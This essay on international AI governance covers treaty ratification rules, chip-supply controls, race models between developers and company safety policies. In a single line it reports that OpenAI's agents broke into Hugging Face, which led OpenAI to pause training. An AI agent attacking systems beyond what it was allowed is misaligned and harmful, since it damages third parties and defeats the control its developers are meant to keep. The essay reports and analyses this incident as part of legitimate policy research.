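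Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview shows what such a delay can achieve. The company told Insurance Journal (2026) that the model found 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software in the first two months. At that rate, a six-month lead would be enough to find about 18,600, though the rate would probably fall as the easier flaws ran out. Somebody still has to write each repair, and users have to install it. As the Firefox result suggests, publishing a repair can show an attacker where to look before most people have installed it.

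By one measure, the lead was already small in August. Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai measured 54% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai and CAISI ran the test differently, but their scores for GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 differed by only two or three points, so the comparison is probably fair for this test. Epoch AI's broader index, though, puts GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from before Mythos Preview. The restriction seems to have gained four or five months in building browser attacks and more in other kinds of hacking.

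The value of a delay depends on how quickly defences improve. Suppose that a capability, once public, brings a 1% chance of catastrophe each month until defenders have caught up, and that they need a year to do so after first gaining access. If everyone gains access at once, the chance of catastrophe over that year is about 11%. A four-month head start for defenders reduces it to about 8%, and a six-month head start to 6%. Z.ai's extra two weeks beyond four months would reduce it by less than half a percentage point. A four-month delay would remove the danger entirely if defenders needed only three months, but would only postpone it if no adequate defence exists.

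For software, the defence is often a patch that takes days or weeks to write. Defences against a new pathogen usually take much longer. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and a head start of four to eight months would have run out before then. The same rules, adopted by the same leading developers, might therefore prevent most of the harm from a model that is good at hacking but little of the harm from one that is good at designing pathogens.

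More adopters do not necessarily delay public access to a dangerous capability. Suppose three leaders develop one in January, and five followers match it, one each month from May to September. All eight would publish their models unless a rule stopped them. If only the three leaders adopt the rule, the public gains access in May. If the four slowest followers join them, the count rises to seven, but the public still gains access in May. If only the fastest follower joins the leaders, the count is four and the public gains access in June.

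## States that stay outside an agreement

Treaty negotiators had to decide which absent states matter long before AI policy existed. A treaty binds its members only after enough states have ratified it, or formally accepted it as law. The simplest threshold is a number of states. Negotiators who fear that important states will stay out sometimes name the states that must join, or require members to account for a certain share of whatever the treaty limits.

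### Treaties that weight their members

| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | Time from adoption to taking effect |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All 44 listed states | Not in force after 30 years |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | 55 parties with 55% of greenhouse gas emissions | 11 months |
| Ballast Water Management Convention (2004) | 30 states with 35% of world merchant tonnage | 13 years |
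| Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling (2009) | 15 states with 40% of tonnage and a minimum capacity for recycling ships | 16 years |

The test-ban treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. It takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 listed states ratifies it, all of which had nuclear reactors when diplomats finished the text (Peace and Health Blog, 2026). Nine of the 44 are not currently parties, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga's ratification in the summer of 2026 brought the number of parties to 179, more than nine in ten of the world's states. But only 35 of those parties are on the list, so the other 144 ratifications, including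 Tonga's, did not bring the treaty any closer to taking effect. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only Britain and France have ratified.

The rule suits nuclear testing because a state that stops while a rival continues may fall behind, and one new test could lead several other states to resume. Requiring all 44 states to ratify means that no state has to stop alone, but it also gives each of them a veto. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, and Russia cited the American failure to ratify when it withdrew its ratification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the treaty's supporters regretted that the listed states that had yet to ratify had made no progress for many years.

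Yet testing has almost stopped. The Korea Times reports more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. All the tests that governments have announced since the treaty opened for signature came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three listed states that never signed. President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. The treaty's organisation has built a worldwide system for detecting explosions, although the treaty has no legal force. The treaty has therefore achieved less than the count of 179 suggests, but more than its failure to take effect suggests. Some of the restraint probably has other causes, since states that had tested hundreds of weapons had less to learn from another test. The restraint is also fragile, as the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing in late 2025.

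The Paris Agreement's rule suits a harm that adds up across countries, because when a state stays out, only its own share is lost and the others' cuts still count. China and the United States, which together produced about 38% of emissions, both joined in September 2016, and the agreement passed its threshold a month later. The United States has since left, rejoined and, in January 2026, left again. The agreement remains in force because the 55% condition applied only at the start. Knowing that an agreement is in force may therefore be a poor guide to how much of the problem it still covers.

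A share rule can also give one country a veto by accident. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that preceded the Paris Agreement, could take effect only if its members included industrial countries responsible for at least 55% of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36%, stayed out. Russia had 17%, so the remaining countries could not reach 55% without it, and the protocol took effect only after Russia ratified in late 2004.

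Shipping conventions count tonnage because a few registries hold most of the world's fleet. When Finland's accession brought the ballast-water convention just past its 35% tonnage threshold in September 2016, 52 states had joined, well above the required 30. The Hong Kong Convention met its conditions for entry into force in June 2023, when Liberia, which has one of the largest registered fleets, and Bangladesh, which scraps a large share of the world's old ships, joined on the same day. Tonnage is an imperfect measure because owners can move ships to laxer registries. The conventions limit this by letting member states apply the rules to any ship that enters their ports, whatever its flag, so an owner gains little from a lax registry unless the ship avoids those ports.

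An AI agreement modelled on the test-ban treaty would take effect only when every state with a developer above the danger threshold had ratified it. It could not give false reassurance by taking effect without one of them, but the least willing state could block it indefinitely. If only a set share of these states had to ratify, the agreement could start earlier, but the least-constrained developer might be in a state that had not ratified.

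### When full participation is stable

Whether states join an agreement and stay in it depends on what each gains by leaving. Caparrós and Finus (2020) analyze these incentives under the weakest-link rule in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*. Their 2016 working paper of the same title also contains the proofs.

In the model, each country chooses and pays for a level of precaution, and everyone's protection equals the lowest level chosen. Each extra step of precaution costs a little more than the one before, and each extra step of protection is worth a little less. Every country therefore has a preferred level, beyond which another step costs it more than the step is worth, even if all the others match it. Without an agreement, protection cannot rise above the most reluctant country's preferred level.

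Countries then decide at the same time whether to join an agreement. Members choose the level that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses the level that is best for itself. An agreement is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Caparrós and Finus also assume that members can pay one another and, generously, that countries always settle on the best outcome open to them.

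If all countries are identical, they already want the same level of protection, so an agreement adds nothing. If they differ and cannot make payments, every agreement that would raise protection is unstable. It must include the most reluctant country, which would have to exceed its preferred level and would do better by leaving. With payments, at least one stable agreement always exists that raises protection and leaves every country better off.

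Payments can make full participation stable if the keen countries would lose more by leaving than the reluctant ones would gain. The working paper gives an example with four countries, in which country i receives bᵢ(10Q − Q²/2) − qᵢ²/2. Here qᵢ is the country's own precaution, Q is the lowest precaution of the four, and bᵢ measures how much the country values protection. The values of b are 4, 5, 5 and 10, so one country is much keener than the rest. The second column below uses invented values of 1, 7, 7 and 9, so one country is much more reluctant than the rest. Both sets add up to 24, so the best level of precaution for the four together is the same.

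| | One keen country (4, 5, 5, 10) | One reluctant country (1, 7, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Protection without an agreement | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Protection if all four agree | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Total gain from full agreement | 4.6 | 178.6 |
| Keen members' losses if each left alone, added up | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Reluctant members' gains if each left alone, added up | 1.2 | 12.8 |
| Stable with payments? | Yes | No |

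In the first case, the keen country can pay the other three enough to keep them in and still be better off. If it stayed out, the other three would have too little money to sustain an agreement of their own. The four-country agreement is stable but the three-country one is not, so a small agreement of willing states is not always easier to sustain than a large one.

In the second case, full agreement is worth almost forty times as much, but it collapses. The three keen countries would pay the reluctant one 12.8 if that were the only way to raise protection from 5 to 8.6. But each expects that if it left, the other two would keep the reluctant country in and protection would hardly fall, so each is willing to pay almost nothing. This fits the general result reported by Caparrós and Finus that when differences between countries help an agreement hold, the gains tend to be small. An agreement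 on AI would be most valuable if one capable state were far more careless than the rest, and judging by the model, this is also when it would be hardest to sustain.

A clause like the one in the test-ban treaty could change the calculation. If the four agreed that the whole agreement would lapse when any member left, each keen country would lose between 56 and 79 by leaving, and together they could easily cover the 12.8. But countries might not believe the threat, because the remaining members would do better to carry on without the one that left.

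The model leaves out competition, although a state that lets its AI developers ignore safety rules may take customers from states that don't, or gain a military advantage over them. It also leaves out mistakes, which help explain why larger groups in laboratory versions of the game tend to fall to the lowest level. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020), a later and plainer restatement by the same economists, lists some remedies that have worked in the laboratory, including letting players exclude others from the group. Governments tried something similar in the pandemic by closing their borders. Closing borders would not keep out a global catastrophe, but states might still deny a state outside the agreement the materials needed to cause one.

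### MIRI's argument for starting with some states

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement based on the idea that risk depends on the least-constrained developer. MIRI wants states to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across nearly all tasks, until someone can build it safely. Its staff believe that superintelligence made with present methods would probably kill everyone. If so, a single careless project outside the agreement could "nullify the caution" of every state inside it.

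MIRI adds that partial adoption could make matters worse, because careful developers would slow down while reckless ones continued. A halt by the leading country alone would probably fail, since the second-place country would catch up and carry on. Countries outside the agreement could also do damage without building anything dangerous. Members would have to pay to monitor them, companies could move forbidden research to them, and researchers might emigrate. Cheaper foreign rivals would also give companies at home a reason to lobby against joining.

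MIRI nevertheless holds that an agreement can work without every state, because training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips. Members would gather their own chips in monitored data centres and check what all users do with them, including foreign customers who rent them online. They would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and forbid their citizens to fund or assist banned research anywhere. States that joined would get access to computing for approved uses, which serves the same purpose as the payments in Caparrós and Finus's model. If a project seemed close to superintelligence, members would respond with sanctions, then cyber operations, and finally the seizure or destruction of hardware.

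### How few states control the chips

The supply chain is narrow enough to make this plausible. According to MIRI, American companies design most AI chips, and Nvidia designs most of those. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the processors, in only a couple of plants. TSMC needs machines that print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Most of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

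Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with certified regulation of frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. He compares the AI supply chain, where many steps have only one to three manufacturers, with nuclear trade, where each good that exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

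A state outside such an agreement would face a weakest-link problem of its own, because members that controlled any one essential part of the chip supply chain could stop it from getting more chips. Four governments (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea) have authority over the companies above, and even if three of them stayed out of the agreement, the fourth might still block a newcomer. If Taiwan refused to sell processors, an outsider's supply would shrink at once, but if the Netherlands stopped selling chipmaking machines, factories could go on using those they already had, perhaps for years.

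MIRI thinks that if China joined as a fifth member, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. The adoption count would be five, compared with 91 for the New Delhi declaration. But adoption would be partial only in the sense that most countries are missing, because MIRI's plan needs nearly every state that matters for frontier AI. MIRI calls both the United States and China key, and its plan has no convincing way to deal with either of them staying out. Sabotaging a data centre is dangerous even in a small state, and sabotaging one in China or the United States could start a war.

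### Ways around the chip controls

Better algorithms are the largest weakness. If outsiders held 1% of the computing power that the leaders use for their biggest models, and improved methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, the outsiders could match today's best models in a little over four years. With 10%, they would need about two. MIRI concedes that algorithmic progress could eventually cancel the members' advantage, though it expects this to take a state with few chips many years. Belfield says that large algorithmic gains, or ways to spread training over many distant sites, would weaken his case considerably. The ban on assisting research should slow such progress, but it is harder to enforce than a limit on chips because researchers can carry algorithms in their memory.

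MIRI considers chips already outside the agreement less of a problem because they wear out and become obsolete. That would help only if algorithmic progress also slowed. If a tenth of an outsider's chips failed each year while methods improved at the rate above, the remaining chips could do 2.7 times as much useful work as the full set had done a year earlier. Even if half failed each year, the outsider would still gain. Old chips can also run open-weights models published before the halt.

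Smuggling could matter even if only a small share of chips is diverted. Suppose factories made ten million advanced chips a year and smugglers diverted 1% of them. If each of those 100,000 chips performed 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run used 40% of that, they could complete 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, in about a month. Belfield proposes a registry that gives each chip a unique number, along with random audits, which would make large diversions harder to hide. A cluster of that size would also draw well over 100 megawatts, and intelligence agencies could look for the power lines and cooling equipment. Smugglers could avoid this by spreading the chips over many small sites, but training would be slower.

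Chinese chipmaking is a larger threat to the plan than smuggling. MIRI says China is trying to reproduce every step of the chip supply chain, and that progress is slow because the hardware is so complex. But the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was already making 7-nanometre-class chips by 2023 without ASML's most advanced machines. Each refusal to sell also gives China another reason to replace the foreign supplier. If China developed a complete supply chain of its own, the Netherlands and Taiwan would lose their power to stop it. China would also have less to fear from leaving an agreement, so an agreement that included China would be more secure if it offered benefits that Chinese factories could not replace.

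A state can also join and then cheat. The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention from 1975 while secretly running a huge weapons programme, and the convention had no inspections that could have exposed it. MIRI proposes inspections at 24 hours' notice, protection for whistleblowers, and a rule that a state which withdraws must spend twelve months helping to neutralise its chips and other assets. These measures would make cheating riskier, but a government could still sign in good faith while a regional authority shielded a laboratory that brought the region jobs and prestige. Testing the government's sincerity would not reveal that.

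MIRI's nuclear precedents offer limited encouragement for an AI treaty. Ideally, it wants at least as much participation as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state has joined. It cites the sanctions on North Korea, which withdrew and built a bomb, and the sabotage of Iran's programme. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all have nuclear weapons. Many people would still call the treaty a success, because without it there might be far more nuclear-armed states, and each additional one adds some danger. The same record would be a considerable achievement for any hazard that adds up in this way. But if, as MIRI holds, a single superintelligence could end humanity, an AI treaty with that record would have failed four times.

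### Whether states would sign

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks that the obstacle to an agreement is political and that better treaty designs will not remove it. The United States has little reason to seek an agreement, because it builds most frontier models and can regulate them at home. Other governments would distrust a Chinese proposal, or fear American anger if they supported one. Smaller powers have little to offer and tend to understand AI less well than the states they hope to restrain. Verification would require the leading powers to let outsiders examine confidential models, or at least to reveal how they made them.

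Leicht also argues that governments keep revising their view of what AI is for, so a compromise over copyright or deepfakes may mean nothing to ministers who later see AI as a question of military power. His example is the EU's AI Act, much of which negotiators had to reopen once AI became a prominent political issue. He therefore expects agreements to be narrow and to follow events. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 came only when Britain could no longer afford to build warships at the same pace and the United States had little need for more. The 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which China and Russia supported, dealt with one risk from one country and did not last.

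Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the policy institute Chatham House. They call binding coordination "close to impossible" at present and expect rapid progress only after a crisis, much as the Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety. They want governments to prepare by drafting treaties with agreed red lines, giving safety institutes formal powers in an emergency, and opening private channels between rivals.

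This advice works only if people survive the crisis. Governments could still respond after a frozen financial system or a serious cyberattack, but not after the first loss of control over a superintelligence as MIRI imagines it. Even if milder crises do come first, waiting could make an agreement harder to enforce, because algorithmic progress and Chinese chipmaking may by then have weakened the chip controls it would rely on. But a draft that no major power will sign constrains nobody. Preparing the texts now, as Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, takes little effort and would be useful on either view.

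Events in late 2026 support parts of both positions. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

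These talks are bilateral, narrow and led from the top, as Leicht predicted, and the incident channel resembles one that Wilkinson and colleagues recommended. The talks also go further than the two papers' gloomier passages suggest. Nothing announced so far limits what any developer may train or release, so the talks have produced nothing that meets the definition of a constraint. They would also add very little to an adoption count, though they involve the two states whose absence would most undermine an agreement. A chip agreement would also need Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory and would not accept as an equal party. The United States would therefore probably have to secure TSMC's cooperation separately.

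## How one developer's rules affect the others

Developers react to one another, so a rule can affect companies that haven't adopted it. Adding up risks developer by developer ignores these effects. A company that sees a careless rival gaining on it may cut its own precautions, and counting adopters then overstates the fall in risk. A careful company or a strict law may also improve the conduct of companies that adopted nothing.

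### A race that only one team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model of how competition can lead AI developers to take fewer precautions. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

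A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is high, capabilities vary widely, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all n teams choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en), so no team benefits from changing its safety at that level. If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

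The number of teams, n, is in the denominator, so safety falls as more teams join. Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger in this model, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. The table applies the paper's formulas to µ = 4 and maximum enmity.

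| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 64% | 65% |

Teams are much safer when they are less hostile to each other, and halving the enmity reduces the 60% in the bottom row to 20%. Adding teams increases the danger, with one exception. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, an extra team can reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. At µ = 4 and half the maximum enmity, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, but 34% with ten.

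Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for teams that all follow the same strategy, but it can also be solved with one team's conduct fixed. With µ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, two bitter rivals who each choose their best response to the other both pick a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team instead takes no precautions whatever its rival does, the rival's best response is to cut its own safety level to 0.33, and the chance of disaster rises to 93%.

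If a rule forces one team to be completely safe and leaves the other free, the free team gains an advantage in the race. It does best by giving up part of that advantage to be safer, raising its safety level from 0.5 to 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls to 12%. If the free team had stayed at 0.5, the chance would have fallen only to 44%, because the safe team would rarely have won. Most of the reduction in risk therefore comes from the free team's response to the rule.

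So the same model produces both a downward and an upward pull. These percentages don't apply to real companies, which release many models and don't compete for a single prize. A company would also be reluctant to take the safe team's role, since that team loses two races out of three. Real enmity also varies from rival to rival. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A careless Chinese developer may therefore put more pressure on Anthropic than an equally careless American one.

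### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have safety policies that allow for their own safeguards to depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if it confirms that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was less specific in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

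Anthropic has moved furthest from its original policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". People usually use this argument to call for rules that cover every developer, but Anthropic uses it to explain why it dropped its unilateral commitment.

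Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its current protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, from industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It also makes three promises that depend on competitors. Two of these concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that are helping to double the pace of AI progress.

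| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can argue that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
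| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

No promise to delay covers the case in which a competitor is close behind and careless. The promise in the second row applies only if all competitors near the frontier are careful, so one careless competitor there is enough to cancel it. If five leading developers each made this promise, an adoption count would show five, but a careless sixth developer at the frontier would leave all five free to go ahead. Even without a known holdout, such promises are less likely to bind than they appear. If each of the five had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that any one developer's four rivals all met it would be only 41%.

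Anthropic can be more careful than its policy promises. Since April, the policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause in other circumstances too, and Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so. For developers outside a credible safety regime, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to resist the most capable attackers. It reasons that developers inside one would not need to guard against theft by each other, so each rival that accepted such a regime would make precautions less burdensome for the rest.

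Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it expected careless competition, though it wrote in July that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". According to Semafor, one executive explained the change by saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as the abandonment of many earlier commitments. Both descriptions can be true. If a company is bound to break a promise to pause once keeping it becomes difficult, replacing the promise early is more honest, but it also removes some of the pressure on other developers to make one.

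### What the companies did under pressure

Events in the second half of 2026 tested how far developers' conduct follows these texts. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its agents' break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI paused some further work in August, while Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). The leading companies had also signed a joint letter about "pacing" the frontier. The pause is better evidence than the letter, because a company that stops work gives something up.

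In November, Anthropic activated part of its scaling policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). On 30 November it announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's share price proves little, but it doesn't support the idea that investors punish any company that slows down alone.

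These delays are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the race model, in which no developer slows down until all of them do. But the delays were limited, since neither company stopped developing AI and OpenAI acted after its own agents had attacked another company. Both companies were already among the developers with the most commitments, so their restraint is weak evidence about what a careless developer would do.

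A longer, mutual slowdown is harder to arrange. In June Anthropic said that several well-funded laboratories in different countries would need to stop under the same conditions and check on each other, because "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", Quartz (2026) reported. Competition law may be another obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that an agreement between rivals to pause could look like an agreement to restrict output, and that even the possibility of a legal case may deter companies from cooperating. He proposes legal safe harbours for safety work. Without them, it is easier for a company to announce what it would do if its rivals were careful than to reach an agreement with those rivals to be careful.

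Felstead also quotes an older promise that has the opposite effect. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. In the race model, this would mean setting enmity towards that rival to zero. The promise applies only if OpenAI judges that the rival shares its values and is careful enough, so it doesn't cover the case that worries Anthropic, where the leading developer is careless.

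### Moving to lighter rules

A strict law can also push developers to move work outside its jurisdiction. A developer could move its headquarters, training runs or product launches, and each move would weaken a different kind of rule. Moving its headquarters does little to avoid a law that covers products offered in the law's territory wherever the developer is based, as the EU's AI Act does. Moving training runs would be more effective against a law that regulated training itself, because a company can rent computers in another country without moving its staff.

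Withholding a product is the easiest of the three. In July 2024 Meta said that it would not release its next image-capable models in the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. Developers elsewhere could still use them. Withholding a model may spare Europeans some local harms, such as the misuse of their personal data, but it does not protect them from a catastrophe that the model causes from outside the EU.

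The threat of leaving can weaken a rule before anyone moves. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, partly by warning that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed it the next month, though he gave other reasons. Developers have little reason to leave over SB 53, the milder law that followed, because its fines are small compared with the cost of moving a laboratory. The big developers' decision to stay in California is therefore poor evidence of how they would react to a law that could stop a training run.

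Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules and standards of evidence for the same reason. Harmonisation would work best among the countries a developer could realistically move to, which must have chips, electricity and skilled people. If another dozen countries without these adopted the same law, a developer's options would hardly change.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Even a rule that every covered company obeys can leave a product less safe if companies outside the rule respond by doing less to make it safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a model of two firms. A developer builds a general-purpose system and chooses how much to invest in its performance and safety. An application company then adapts the system for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes, and can improve both.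 The two firms share the revenue, which grows with performance and safety, and each further improvement in either costs more than the last. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the general-purpose system, the finished product or both.

In the paper's basic example, the firms split the revenue equally. With no rule, the model maker brings safety up to 0.25 and the application company adds another 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. If the regulator bars the application company from selling anything below 0.4, the product becomes less safe, even though it already exceeded that level. The model maker can now cut its safety work to zero, because the application company must reach 0.4 alone or leave the market. The model maker loses a little revenue on the less safe product but saves more than that in costs.

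Without the floor, the model maker would not gain by leaving safety work to the application company. The application company would add only its usual 0.25, and the model maker would lose more revenue than it saved. The floor guarantees that the application company will add more. In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and a lower one changes nothing.

| Rule | Model maker's safety investment | Application company's addition | Safety of the product |
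|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Product must reach 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model must reach 0.5 and product 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The model maker earns most when only the product must reach 0.6, because the application company then does all the safety work. But the bottom row is the safest, and both firms earn more there than they would with no rule. Each would have liked to invest more if it could rely on the other, and the rule gives them an assurance that a private promise could not. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic, as in this example, and both firms would invest in performance and safety without regulation, then some weak rule on the application company backfires. In their simulations, the problem remains even when the firms can renegotiate how they share the revenue. A rule on the model maker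 alone never backfires.

A "weak" floor is one no higher than the level the firms would have reached anyway. The result also assumes that customers pay more for safety, that the regulator catches every violation, and that the application company can make up for whatever the model maker leaves out. These assumptions fit some AI products better than others. Most of the analysis has one firm at each stage, so a model maker does not risk losing its customers to a safer competitor. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer stresses that the economic model does not measure any existing law.

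The assumptions fit catastrophic risk only in part. A medical software maker can test its product's summaries, but it can do nothing about theft of the underlying AI model or what the developer's staff do with an unreleased version. Customers may also pay little for protection against a harm that would mostly fall on other people, and in the model there is no backfire if the firms would have spent nothing on safety without the rule. The result is most worrying for laws on companion chatbots, hiring tools and similar uses, which make up much of the American state total. Each such law raises the count by one, but a badly placed one could make the underlying AI model less safe.

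### How strict standards spread

A large market's rules can affect products sold elsewhere. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford used the term "Brussels effect" for a pattern in which companies that must meet strict EU standards in Europe apply them everywhere, because maintaining two versions of a product would cost more. Frontier AI fits this pattern well at the training stage, because a company trains a very expensive model once. Any risk assessment or security measure it carries out for the European regulator therefore also protects users in Brazil.

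The Brussels effect applies less well after a model is trained, because a developer can easily change filters, features and launch dates country by country. Grok's makers promised to stop the chatbot from undressing people in images only where that was illegal. Meta withheld models from the EU without changing its products elsewhere. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for the EU safety duties that concern the model itself, and weakest for limits on who may use it and how.

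American states copy each other's AI laws. New York's governor, for example, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to the text of California's SB 53. GovAI traces both laws, and part of the EU's AI Act, to voluntary frameworks that companies had written first. Practices that one company chose therefore became legal duties for its competitors, which raised the standard they had to meet.

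The second state law, New York's, mostly added another regulator, because SB 53 already covered the largest American developers. Copying a law helps most when the copy covers a developer that the original missed. The number of laws could even fall while constraint increased, if Congress replaced the state laws with one strong national law. But a federal law could also cancel state laws without clearly improving on them. A draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in the autumn, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

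Frameworks also spread from company to company. OpenAI published one in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the deadline they had accepted at Seoul, though xAI's was a draft that it completed that August. xAI's failing grade in the 2026 safety index suggests that its practices had changed less than its written policies. Z.ai, by contrast, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks even though it had not published the framework it had promised.

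Amodei thinks good practice spreads through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is believable, since laboratories compete hard for staff, but the evidence comes from someone whose company benefits from the story. Amodei also admits that a company can do more to improve its rivals' practices when it leads, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

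His clearest recent example is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed on its own to using them in the autumn and has begun working with them, and the White House Accord recommended similar steps for the industry. Anthropic's example was probably not the only reason for that recommendation, because Meta's chief executive supplied the draft. So far only Anthropic has reported a change in practice, while the Accord's other parties have mostly just signed it.

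### Which pull is stronger

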